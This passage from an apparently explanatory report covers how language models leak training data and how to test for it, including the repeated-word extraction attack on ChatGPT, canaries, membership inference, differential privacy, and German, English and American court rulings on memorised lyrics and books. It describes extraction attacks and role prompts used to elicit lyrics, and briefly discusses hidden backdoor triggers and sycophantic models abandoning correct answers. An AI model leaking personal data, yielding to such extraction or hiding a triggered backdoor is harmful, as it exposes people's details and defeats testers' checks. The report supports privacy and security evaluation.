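The researchers counted a match only if it was at least 50 tokens long, the usual standard for books. To check that this was long enough, they had compared one of the largest text collections with news articles written after it was assembled. Apart from quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe.

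The dataset still missed many outputs that were on the web. When the researchers searched Google by hand for text from 494 outputs, they found 150, compared with 70 in their dataset.

The researchers searched 15,000 outputs for names, birthdays, telephone numbers, email addresses and similar details, then looked up each candidate in the web data. They found real personal information in 16.9% of the outputs. Of the outputs that appeared to contain personal information, 85.8% contained real information. The rest may have contained invented details, or real ones from pages outside the dataset. All the outputs came from this extraction method, so the 16.9% figure does not measure how often ordinary ChatGPT replies contained somebody's details. The researchers put the number of people affected in the dozens.

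### OpenAI's response and later attacks

The team discovered the flaw on 11 July 2023, told OpenAI on 30 August and waited 90 days before publishing. Other people noticed the odd behaviour in early August but did not realise that the text came from the training data.

Soon after publication, ChatGPT began flagging such requests as violations of its terms of service, according to 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’*. Neowin's *Asking ChatGPT to repeat a word may now be a violation* points out that the terms prohibited automated data extraction but not, explicitly, asking for repeated words.

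Blocking a prompt leaves the memorised text in the model's parameters, and Nasr and colleagues had already shown that a standard test could easily miss that text. They took the 1,000 longest passages they had recovered, gave ChatGPT all but the last 50 tokens of each, and asked for the rest. ChatGPT completed only 3.5% exactly, so a developer who ran only this test on the finished chatbot would have missed nearly all of the passages it was known to have memorised. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct completed 75% of the same passages.

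The repeated-word prompt did not work on any other commercial model the team tried. However, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the version presented at the ICLR conference, describes two attacks that undo a model's training as an assistant. The attacks recovered thousands of training examples from popular commercial models. OpenAI's block on one kind of request therefore addressed only one route to the data, not the more general weakness behind it.

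### Why a phone number needs a different test

A telephone number is only a few tokens long, so a test that requires a 50-token match will count it only if the model also reproduces the surrounding text, even though the number alone is enough for someone to call it.

Lowering the threshold creates false alarms. There are ten billion possible ten-digit numbers, so if a collection of web text contained 100 million of them, a number a model invented at random would match one about 1% of the time. Finding the number next to the right person's name is much better evidence that the model didn't invent it.

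A famous novel appears many times in training data, in whole or in part, while a private number may appear only once. Models memorise repeated text more readily, so their ability to reproduce popular books is a poor guide to whether they will reproduce rare personal details.

Low average rates are also less reassuring when a chatbot is widely used. If a chatbot revealed somebody's phone number in one reply per million, a test of 10,000 replies would have a 99% chance of finding nothing. But a service that gave 100 million replies a day would reveal about 100 numbers daily, each of which could expose somebody to harassment or fraud.

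### Planting a secret before training

A developer can avoid some of these problems by putting artificial secrets into the training data. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, call these random strings canaries. The developer knows the text of each canary and how often it occurs. After training, the developer checks whether the model gives the canary a higher probability than other strings that the developer could equally well have chosen.

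Let |*R*| be the number of possible strings, and rank them from most to least probable according to the model. The score, called exposure, is

exposure = log₂ |*R*| − log₂ (rank of the planted string)

In one experiment the canary was "The random number is 281265017". There are a billion possible nine-digit strings, and the trained model ranked this one first, so its exposure was

log₂ 1,000,000,000 − log₂ 1 ≈ 29.9

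That is the highest possible score. A rank of 1,000 would have given about 19.9, and a rank in the middle of the list would have given 1, which is typical of a string the model has not memorised. The second-ranked string differed from the canary by a single digit, and the model gave it about one-fifteenth of the canary's probability.

A model may not output the secret even when the secret ranks first. The canary begins with 2, but the model's most probable digit after "The random number is" was 0, so greedy decoding would have got the first digit wrong. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which applies the same formula to fine-tuned models, therefore measures exposure and recovery separately. Exposure can also reveal slight memorisation in a model that never outputs the secret.

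Scoring every possible string is often too slow, but a tester can score a random sample. Exposure equals −log₂ of the share of all possible strings to which the model assigns at least the canary's probability. This is closely related to the false-alarm calculation for extracted passages, but on a logarithmic scale. A sample of 5,000 alternatives can show an exposure of at most about 12.3, so Carlini and colleagues also fitted a curve to the scores to estimate higher values.

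Researchers tested Smart Compose, Google's tool for suggesting how to finish a sentence in an email, by planting random phrases, called canaries, in its training data. Google trained the tool on the emails of millions of users, so a leak would have been serious. The researchers planted each phrase between one and 10,000 times in a training run of more than a billion sequences. The rarest phrases left no measurable trace. Even a phrase planted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10, which put it in about the top thousandth of possible phrases but far from first. In contrast, a small translation model fully memorised a canary that appeared four times among 100,000 pairs of sentences.

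Canaries are most useful for choosing a training method. Carlini and colleagues found settings that gave nearly the same accuracy but very different exposure. But the test has to begin before training and requires the model's probabilities. It measures memorisation of artificial strings, so the developer has to choose strings that resemble the real secrets.

### Judging whether a text was in the training data

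Membership inference means judging whether a particular text was in a model's training data, even if the model does not output the text. This can be a privacy problem by itself. For example, if a model was trained on data from one clinic's patients, showing that a person's record was included reveals that they were a patient there.

One of the strongest methods, the likelihood ratio attack, compares the target with many reference models. The tester trains each reference model on a random half of a pool of texts, so about half of the models have seen any given text. For that text, the tester records the −log *p* penalty that each model receives. Models that trained on it tend to have lower penalties. The tester then calculates

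probability of the target's penalty among models that saw the text / probability of that penalty among models that did not

A high ratio suggests that the target trained on the text.

For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models to measure how well membership inference works. They reported the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen training text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen text from outside the training data. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

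With 128 reference models and a normal amount of training data, the AUC peaked at 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters. It showed no steady trend with model size, and was only 0.553 for the largest model, which had about a billion parameters. Repeating the training data had a clearer effect. Training a 44-million-parameter model twice on half as much data, instead of once on the full amount, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

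These are weak results for a method that requires training over a hundred extra models. Some earlier studies reported an AUC of about 0.8 with methods that need much less computation, but they used texts from before a model's cutoff date as members and later texts as non-members. Old and new texts differ in subject and vocabulary, so a test can tell them apart without detecting whether the model was trained on them. In properly controlled comparisons, the methods that need less computation often barely beat guessing.

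Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between how easily they could identify a text as training data and how easily they could extract it. A developer therefore can't use a poor membership inference result as evidence that extraction will fail. The models in the study were small by current standards, and the results may differ for models trained on the same text many times.

Even a high score cannot by itself prove that a company trained on somebody's text. The European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) cites a paper by Zhang, Das and colleagues, *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. To estimate the false-alarm rate, the accuser needs to know what scores the text would get from similar models that had not trained on it. For a commercial chatbot, that would mean retraining the model without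 the text, using data and methods that the company keeps secret. Scores for texts written after the model was trained are a poor substitute, because those texts also differ in other ways.

A canary avoids this difficulty. Suppose a website owner picks one code at random from a million and puts it on a page. If a model was never exposed to the page or a copy of it, the chance that it ranks that code first among the million is one in a million. The owner has to plant the code before the company collects its data, and needs access to the model's probabilities to check the ranking. A long verbatim extract can also provide strong evidence of exposure.

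### A guarantee in place of a test

Differential privacy limits how much any one piece of training data can affect the finished model. It is a mathematical guarantee about the training procedure, so it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

Let *D* be the training data and *D*′ the same data with one record blanked out. A training procedure *M* is differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible outcomes,

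P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ *e*^ε × P(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*) + δ

and the same holds with *D* and *D*′ exchanged. Smaller values of ε and δ give more protection.

Google's one-billion-parameter model VaultGemma has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Since *e*² is about 7.4, adding a particular record to the training data can raise the chance of an output from one in a million to at most about 7.4 in a million. The protection is weaker for secrets that are easy to guess, since a 10% chance could rise to as much as about 74%.

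The technical report *VaultGemma* (2025) describes how Google achieved this. At each training step, the program limits how far any single record can move the parameters, then adds random noise to the combined change. Each step used about 518,000 records so that what the records had in common would stand out from the noise. When the researchers gave the model 50-token openings from roughly a million training samples, they detected no memorisation, whereas they found some in every earlier version of Gemma they compared.

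The privacy came at a considerable cost in performance:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |

*VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), Google's announcement of the model, compares its usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. VaultGemma is based on the Gemma 2 recipe, which is older than Gemma 3's design, so privacy may not account for the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3.

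The loss on TriviaQA is especially large because a model that cannot retain rare details also loses rare facts. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured the accuracy of longer answers. VaultGemma's average factual score was 43.2% on AI topics and 39.5% on science topics, compared with 51.9% and 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. Reducing leakage can therefore make a model's answers less accurate.

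VaultGemma's guarantee also depends on what counts as one record, which Google set as a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Sinha and McKenna explain that if a fact occurs in only one sequence, the model responds much as if it had never been trained on it, but it can still learn a fact that appears in many. A phone number copied across several websites therefore gets much less protection than one that appears on a single page. With five copies in separate sequences, the limit on how much they can multiply the probability of an output rises from *e*² to *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000, which is too loose to be of much use.

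Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested this weak point in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, using about 14,500 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B and 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B. This is compatible with Google's result, because a random sample of training text consists mostly of passages that are repeated much less often.

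Diwan and colleagues also gave VaultGemma 200 simple prompts asking for the contact details of people with common names. Two of the replies contained information about real people. The researchers did not have the training data, so they could not show that the model had memorised this information. If a developer knows which data belongs to which person, the privacy guarantee can treat everything from that person as one record, which fits the purpose better.

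### When a model counts as anonymous

European law gives developers a practical reason to care about the risk of extraction. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, does not apply to anonymous information. If a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous, using it does not by itself involve processing that data. Ireland's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, when such a model counts as anonymous.

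In its opinion of December 2024, the EDPB rejected the idea that a trained model is always anonymous because it stores only numbers. Regulators have to decide case by case, and two things must both be insignificant for every person whose data the developer used:

- the likelihood that somebody could extract personal data directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods
- the likelihood that queries would produce such data, whether or not the user intended it

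The assessment has to cover all the means the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. An attack that costs $200 would be hard to exclude. Regulators may expect more testing of a public model than of one that only a company's employees can use. An output filter can help against extraction through queries but may do nothing to stop extraction directly from the weights.

The opinion does not set a numerical limit for "insignificant". It lists several kinds of test, including membership inference and regurgitation, but says that passing them is evidence only of resistance to the attacks tested, not proof of anonymity. ChatGPT is an example, because the standard test found so little of what a different prompt could recover. Regulators should also examine how the developer selected and filtered the data, whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, and what records it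 kept. If the records do not show that the measures worked, a regulator can find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

Differential privacy would be strong evidence, but VaultGemma's version might not be conclusive. Its guarantee applies to each sequence, but the opinion is about protecting each person, whose details may appear in many sequences.

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, adopted in July 2026, update the general test for anonymous data. Data passes if nobody can isolate the record of one individual, link it to other information about them, or infer information about them. Data that fails one of these criteria needs further analysis but is not automatically personal. Under the draft, the same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. In its example, a hospital sends extracts from patient records to an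 independent research institute, and whether the extracts are personal data for the institute depends on what the institute could do with them.

The EDPB's separate draft guidelines on web scraping (2026) treat measures against memorisation and regurgitation as relevant safeguards when developers scrape training data. Both drafts were open for public comment until 30 October 2026, according to Hunton's *EDPB adopts guidelines on anonymous data, web scraping and blockchain*.

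## Song lyrics and the German case against OpenAI

Copyright law raises the question of whether a model that can reproduce a text also contains a copy of it, which is close to the question Ireland's regulator put to the EDPB. On 11 November 2025 a Munich court decided that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained copies of the lyrics to nine German songs. GEMA, which licenses music in Germany on behalf of songwriters and publishers, had sued two OpenAI companies. The court found that they had infringed copyright both by storing the lyrics in the models' parameters and by reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers.

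### Nine songs and a few short prompts

LG München I's judgment *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025) lists well-known songs such as Kristina Bach's "Atemlos", Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken" and Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". GEMA's lawyers gave ChatGPT a song's title and asked for the lyrics. In some chats they asked for the chorus first, then the first and second verses.

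The lawyers put some of these questions to the ordinary chatbot, running GPT-4, and others to custom assistants based on GPT-4o. They had told the custom assistants to consider themselves experts who knew all song lyrics and could reproduce them correctly and completely. Neither the chatbot nor the assistants searched the web.

The answers contained altered but recognisable lyrics. OpenAI called nearly all of the answers hallucinations and accused GEMA of provoking them by trying the prompts several times and casting the assistants as experts.

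OpenAI submitted a riddle to show that a user can steer a chatbot into producing lyrics. The riddle had thirteen small tasks, whose answers formed a sentence. The tasks included finding another word for "without breath", multiplying six by six, and giving the surname of Germany's goalkeeper in the 2014 World Cup final. The result combined two lines of "Atemlos" with two from "36 Grad", another of the nine songs.

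The riddle's author had to supply the lyrics piece by piece, whereas GEMA's prompts contained little more than a title. The court thought this difference made GEMA's account more plausible.

### From the answers to the parameters

The court inferred that the lyrics were in the models' parameters by ruling out other explanations for the chatbot's answers, though nobody in the case had located them there. The prompts did not contain the lyrics, and the chatbot had not looked them up. The court found that coincidence was not credible for texts of that length and complexity, citing the essay *The Files are in the Computer* by Cooper and Grimmelmann. OpenAI did not dispute that the lyrics had been in the training data.

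This last fact made memorisation much easier to prove than in most of the book experiments, where researchers had to infer from a match that a company had trained on the book. According to the court, a tester who knows the training data can establish memorisation by comparing it with the model's answers to simple prompts, provided the text is long enough. Otherwise the tester can examine the probability the model assigned to each token.

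The objection to the expert role is weaker than it sounds, because an instruction to recite lyrics correctly may make a chatbot more likely to try but does not contain the words of "Männer". A negative control could have tested this directly, since the same assistant should fail on a song released after its training ended. The court did not rely on such a control in its reasoning on memorisation, but one would probably have changed little because the training data was undisputed and the matches were long.

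### Why the stored lyrics count as a copy

German courts treat any physical fixation of a work as a copy if it can make the work perceptible to the human senses, directly or indirectly. The German rule is based on EU law, which covers reproduction "by any means and in any form". An MP3 file counts as a copy, even though it needs a player to be heard and compression has removed part of the sound.

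OpenAI argued that its models' parameters reflect patterns learned from the whole of the training data, and that no identifiable set of parameters represents "Atemlos". It said the probability of a particular sequence of words arises only when the model processes a prompt. On this view, "memorisation" means only that a model sometimes outputs training text.

GEMA replied that training fixes the parameters, so the same input always produces the same probabilities, and any variation comes from the decoding procedure, which OpenAI chooses. GEMA's account better explains where the lyrics come from, because a prompt that names a song determines which probabilities the model calculates but cannot supply several verses that are not in the prompt.

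The court held that it was enough that the model could generate statistically likely token sequences that recognisably reproduce the lyrics, and that nobody has to isolate the parameters responsible. It compared the lyrics in the model to an image in a progressive JPEG file, where the information is also scattered. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* notes that the court left open exactly how memorisation works.

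In TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*, the copyright scholar Andres Guadamuz objects to describing memorisation as storage. The comparison with compressed files is limited, because an MP3 player produces the same recording from a file each time, while ChatGPT mixed real lyrics with invented ones. The court's test also needs the word "likely", because a language model gives some probability to almost any text, and without a lower limit every model would count as containing a copy of every song.

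### Data mining and the user's part

OpenAI's main defence was an exception for text and data mining, which lets companies copy works they can lawfully access to analyse them automatically, unless the owner has reserved the right. LG München I divided the process into three phases: preparing the training data, training the model, and using the finished model. It accepted that the exception covers copies made in the first phase, but held that it does not cover lyrics that remain in a finished model, because they do not serve the analysis.

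OpenAI also claimed the broader exception for research organisations, arguing that its parent company was a non-profit. The court rejected this claim too, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*.

The parties disputed who had made the copies of the lyrics in the model's answers. GEMA pointed to the text in the memory of the user's device and in the chat history on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI said that the user makes these copies, because the prompt determines what the model writes. The court held OpenAI responsible because the company controlled the process. It added that control can pass to a user who provokes an output, but that asking for the lyrics of a named song is not provocation.

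Under the Munich rule, a user who bypasses a model's safeguards and then sends hundreds of requests to continue, as in the extraction methods described earlier, might be responsible for the resulting text. The same experiment could still be evidence against the developer, because the developer's training put the text into the parameters.

### The order and the appeal

The court prohibited OpenAI from reproducing the nine lyrics in its models and, separately, from reproducing them or making them publicly available in a chatbot's answers. Each breach can cost up to €250,000. OpenAI must disclose how extensively it used the lyrics and what it earned from doing so, and must pay damages, to be set in a later proceeding. The court dismissed one claim, that ChatGPT had violated the writers' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them.

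An output filter could satisfy the second prohibition but not the first. OpenAI told the court that research had found no way to make a model unlearn particular content, and that it might have to withdraw its service from Germany. GEMA answered that the company could buy licences or train a new model on data it had actually deduplicated. OpenAI asked for at least six months to adapt. The court refused and found the company negligent because the risk of memorisation had been known since 2021, according to Thyagarajan in *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright*.

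OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that it disagreed with the ruling, which it said concerned "a limited set of lyrics". *KI-Urteil* (2026), an article on the German music site laut.de, reports that the case was still under appeal at Munich's higher regional court on 31 July 2026. GEMA can enforce the two prohibitions before the appeal is decided, but it must first put up €200,000 as security for each.

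On the same day in July, the regional court ruled for GEMA in a second case, against the music generator Suno. The court again held that memorisation in a model is reproduction, according to Conventus Law. It also applied American law to the training Suno had carried out in the United States, and rejected the fair use defence. This ruling is not final either. It confirms the court's position but adds no independent support, since the higher court could overturn the reasoning in both cases.

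### The English ruling on model weights

A week before the first Munich judgment, the High Court of England and Wales reached an apparently opposite conclusion in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. Getty, a picture agency, had sued the maker of Stable Diffusion, an image-generating model. The judge, Joanna Smith, held that the model's weights were not an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs, because they did not store the photographs and never had. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* presents the two decisions as a sharp divergence.

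The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest, because the courts considered different facts. Getty argued that the weights were an infringing copy because making them had involved copying its photographs. It did not claim that the weights contained the photographs. GEMA claimed that the parameters contained the lyrics themselves, and supported this with ChatGPT's answers.

Getty had dropped two other claims during the trial. One was about training, but Getty had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. The other was about particular outputs, and Stability AI had blocked the prompts that produced them. The judge therefore did not have to decide what would follow if someone proved that a model could reproduce a photograph almost exactly. She later gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy".

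### American rulings without the outputs

In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled on the training of language models. Both decisions depended on fair use, an American defence under which copying can be lawful, depending on its purpose, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors said that Anthropic's models retained compressed versions of their books. Judge William Alsup assumed this was true and still found that the training was fair use. The authors had not alleged that Claude gave users infringing copies, and Alsup indicated that the case would have been different if Claude had done so. He did not extend the fair use defence to the pirated books Anthropic had kept in a central library, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle that part of the case.

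In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case brought by thirteen authors, tests showed that Llama produced no more than about 50 words from any of their books, even with prompts designed to make it recite them. Judge Vince Chhabria considered this too little to matter and ruled for Meta, but stressed that these authors had made the wrong arguments and that others might win.

Researchers usually require a match of about 37 words for one successful extraction, so a researcher could record a 50-word passage as proof of memorisation. The judge found that a passage of that length could not harm the market for a novel. Both conclusions can be right, because a match can be too long to be a coincidence without letting anyone read the book that way, which was the judge's concern.

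A later finding that Llama can write out almost all of the first Harry Potter book does not help Richard Kadrey either, because each author has to prove a case about their own books.

The effort needed to extract a text also matters in *New York Times v. Microsoft and OpenAI*. The newspaper's complaint, filed in December 2023, included a hundred examples of GPT-4 reproducing its articles. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts and had put parts of the articles into its prompts. If so, any article text that GPT-4 reproduced beyond what was in the prompts would still be evidence of memorisation, but the examples would be much weaker evidence that ordinary readers use ChatGPT to avoid paying for the newspaper.

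### Answers that come from a live search

Europe's highest court has not yet decided these questions. GEMA asked the Munich judges to refer their case to it, but they did not. The European court's first case on generative AI, *Like Company v. Google*, comes from Hungary, where a publisher complained that the Gemini chatbot had used its news articles. An Advocate General, who advises the court before it rules, gave an opinion on 3 November 2026. The opinion is not binding, and the court had not yet ruled, according to EconoTimes' *EU Court Adviser Says Gemini Answers May Breach Press Publishers' Rights* (2026).

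*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) advises the court not to answer the questions about training, because nothing supports the assumption that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. Szpunar discusses them anyway and considers that training involves reproducing protected works, but warns that some of his views on these hypothetical questions are provisional. Hong, who covered the earlier hearing for Courthouse News, reports that a judge asked Google about the risk of memorisation. Google's lawyer conceded that statistical systems cannot completely exclude it, but said there was no evidence of it in this case.

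The rest of the opinion concerns articles that Gemini fetches from the web while answering a question. Szpunar thinks that reusing them can infringe publishers' rights in some circumstances. This text does not come from the model's parameters, so reusing it is not leakage of training data, and a complete ban on memorisation would not prevent it. It therefore mattered that GEMA's tests involved no web search, because otherwise the lyrics would not have been evidence of what the models had stored.

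### What one answer can prove

The plaintiff had to convince the Munich court that these nine lyrics were in these two models. Researchers usually want to know how often a model reproduces its training data, which requires many attempts on a representative sample. Overwhelming evidence that the models contain particular lyrics can therefore be nearly useless for estimating that rate.

Suppose that a chatbot gives a 40-token chorus exactly. Assume, generously, that a model that had never seen the song would guess each token correctly half the time. Its chance of producing the whole chorus would be

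0.5⁴⁰ ≈ 9 × 10⁻¹³

or about one in a trillion. If GEMA's lawyers had secretly tried a thousand times and kept only the success, the chance would still be about one in a billion. Repeated attempts therefore do little to weaken the evidence of memorisation. The real answers contained changes, which makes coincidence somewhat easier, but the court was looking at much more text than one chorus.

If the lawyers tried repeatedly and submitted only the successful chat, however, it does not show how often the model gives the chorus. A model that gives it 90% of the time will probably do so on the first try, but one that gives it 1% of the time has a 95% chance of doing so at least once in 300 tries, and the screenshot would look the same. Even if the lawyers tried just once and succeeded, a standard 95% confidence interval for the rate would run from 2.5% to 100%.

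The choice of songs creates a similar problem. GEMA picked famous songs whose lyrics appear on many websites, and OpenAI complained that they were a small and deliberately chosen part of GEMA's repertoire. That would be a serious flaw in a survey of what share of GEMA's songs a model can reproduce, because such an estimate needs a random sample. If the model reproduced none of 300 randomly drawn songs, the true share would probably be below 1%. That result would reassure a developer, but it would not be a defence for copying "Atemlos".

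The parties also disagreed about how often models memorise training data. GEMA said that models memorise at least 1% of it, and quoted OpenAI as calling memorisation a "rare bug". The frequency does not determine whether the nine lyrics were in the models. It matters more when a court considers damages or whether an order is proportionate.

Courts and researchers also measure a match differently. Researchers set a minimum length, which is the same for a poem as for a website's terms of service, while a court asks whether the answer recognisably contains the writer's own creative expression. A short chorus can meet the court's test even if it is shorter than the researchers' 50-token minimum. OpenAI argued that the fragments of "36 Grad" and "Männer" were too slight to be protected, but the court's order covers all nine songs. A developer that tests only for long verbatim matches could therefore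 find none and still lose a case like GEMA's.

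## Which tests find which kind of vulnerability

GEMA's lawyers needed only access to ChatGPT and the original texts to show that it could reproduce the lyrics of nine songs. They could not have ruled out a backdoor in its parameters with the same tools. The table compares tests for the eight cases. A clean result means that the tester found no failures.

| Case | Access needed | Standard of correctness | Unit counted | Negative control | What a clean result shows |
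|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-trained tokens | Outputs and the token list; weights speed up the search | The model repeats the token exactly | Token | Ordinary words and nonsense strings | After a full search, no single token fails these prompts |
| Poisoned backdoors | Usually the weights, often with clean models for comparison | The model behaves like a sound one on the same input | Model | Clean models with similar fine-tuning | This method found no backdoor of the kinds it can detect |
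| Altered or rounded weights | The weights, in the format that will run | The model works as well as before the change | Altered weight or model | The unaltered model, tested twice | The changes tested do little harm |
| Invented answers | Outputs | The answer agrees with a reliable reference | Answer | Answers already known to be right | False answers to questions like these are rare |
| Sycophancy | Outputs, over several turns | The model keeps a right answer when the user disagrees | Right answer abandoned | The same question, asked neutrally again | The model seldom gives way to this kind of pressure |
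| Books | Outputs and the book | The output has no long match with the book | Passage, or share of the book | A book published after training | This procedure recovers no long passage |
| Personal data | Outputs and the training data, or a planted secret | The output reveals no real person's details | Reply, or personal detail | Secrets that nobody planted | These prompts revealed nothing in this many replies |
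| Song lyrics | Outputs and the lyrics | The output does not recognisably reproduce the song | Song | A song released after training | These prompts did not produce these lyrics |

### What an outsider can check

An outsider can test a closed model's behaviour fairly well. Anyone can compare a chatbot's answers with a reference book, or disagree with a correct answer and see whether the chatbot changes it. The tester should use a new account, because stored information about the user can affect the answers.

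Leakage is harder to test because companies seldom publish their training data. Evertz, Risse and colleagues note in *Chasing Shadows* (2025) that OpenAI described GPT-4's data only as a mixture of licensed, created and publicly available sources. An outsider who owns a copy of a novel can still check a model's output for long passages that match it. People can also ask a chatbot for their own phone number with web search switched off, and they will know whether the answer is right.

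People without access to a model's weights cannot test for most technical defects, because they cannot set a weight to zero, calculate a checksum or compare the model with a clean copy. They can test a trigger phrase only if they already suspect it.

Glitch tokens are the main exception, because they can be found using only a model's outputs and its token list. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (Willison, 2025) describes a search that told the models to repeat each string and nothing else. One model treated the token " Nameeee" as an emoji or a mathematical expression.

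An outsider may not know which model they are testing. One name can cover several versions or levels of quantisation, and Evertz and colleagues found that such differences affected how well models resisted jailbreaks. More than a fifth of the 72 papers they reviewed on language models and security did not identify the exact model. A tester can record the date and version, and repeat a fixed set of prompts to see whether the answers change. That might reveal an update, but not whether the company changed the weights, the system prompt or a filter.

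Outsiders can therefore often prove that a closed model has a fault, but can seldom rule one out. They have to rely on the developer, or on an auditor with deeper access, to check for backdoors and damaged weights.

### One output, several verdicts

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the first page of a copyrighted novel, and it recites the page exactly. It followed the request and answered accurately, so it passes tests of normal function and truthfulness. It fails a leakage test because every word matches the book. If it had invented a page and presented it as the real one, it would have passed the leakage test but failed the truthfulness test.

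Whether an incoherent answer passes a test also depends on how the test defines failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that 6.10% of one GPT-OSS model's answers were incoherent. These answers are failures under the broadest of the study's three definitions, but they would pass a test that counts only harmful answers as failures. A developer who relied on such a test could miss a damaged model.

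Percentages of tokens, answers and book pages also can't be ranked on a single scale of risk, because their units differ. For example, Land and Bartolo confirmed 200 faulty tokens in GPT-J, or 0.4% of its vocabulary. These tokens are rare in ordinary text, so far fewer than 0.4% of ordinary prompts would contain one.

A negative control should match the real test except that the failure is absent. In a test for invented answers, for example, the tester can give the grader answers known to be correct and count how many it marks as wrong.

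### The rule of three

A test with no failures does not show that the failure rate is zero. If a model fails on a share *p* of prompts, the chance that *n* independent prompts produce no failures is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5%. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the exact solution for medical trials in which no patient has a particular side effect:

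*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

There is a simple approximation. Taking logarithms of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, a tester who finds no failures in 3,000 prompts can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/3,000, or 0.1%. The exact formula gives 0.0998%. If the true rate were 0.1%, a test of this size would still find no failures about one time in twenty.

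The same rule applies to negative controls. By the exact formula, a single clean control puts the false-alarm rate only below 95%.

### Ordinary questions

The rule of three suits ordinary questions because a tester can draw them at random from what people ask. If a bank's chatbot correctly answers 3,000 questions drawn at random from its customer records, fewer than about one in 1,000 future answers should be wrong, as long as customers keep asking the same sorts of questions. Thirty questions with a hundred slightly different wordings each would not justify this conclusion, because the answers would not be independent.

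The grader must also recognise wrong answers. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing medical studies, advises reviewers who find no reported side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If a grader catches only a share *s* of the failures and finds none in *n* answers, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3/*n* to 3/(*sn*). For a grader that misses half the failures, 3,000 answers with none detected give a limit of 0.2% instead of 0.1%.

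Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change a tester's mind. If a model gives harmful answers either 1% or 0.5% of the time, and the tester initially considers both rates equally likely, then 520 prompts without a harmful answer, the size of a common safety benchmark, lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers it only to about 44%. A clean benchmark result can therefore be strong evidence about common failures but very weak evidence about rare ones.

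### Unknown triggers

When a backdoor's trigger is unknown, the rule of three does not bound how often the backdoor works once the trigger appears. If a share *q* of the test prompts contains the trigger, and the backdoor works with probability *b* when the trigger is present, the test measures a failure rate of *qb*. If no prompt contains the trigger, *q* is zero and the test finds no failures, even if the backdoor works every time the trigger appears.

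The tester can still correctly say that fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary prompts cause a failure. But an attacker who knows the trigger will not send ordinary prompts. Testing another million ordinary prompts would not reveal the vulnerability unless some happened to contain the trigger or something close to it.

A test designed to separate clean models from backdoored ones can provide much more evidence per attempt than a benchmark prompt. In Kaur's example, a procedure succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed attempt is as informative as about 4,400 prompts that draw no harmful response, on a benchmark used to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%.

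Microsoft's scanner missed 5 of the 41 models with the main type of backdoor in its tests. If one model in ten had such a backdoor, and false alarms were negligible, a clean scan would reduce the chance that a particular model has one from 10% to about 1.3%. This estimate holds only for backdoors like those tested.

### Rare leaks and millions of requests

The expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the number of requests. The table shows how many failures in 10 million requests would still be consistent with a test that found none.

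| Clean test prompts | Failure rate could be as high as | Failures in 10 million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

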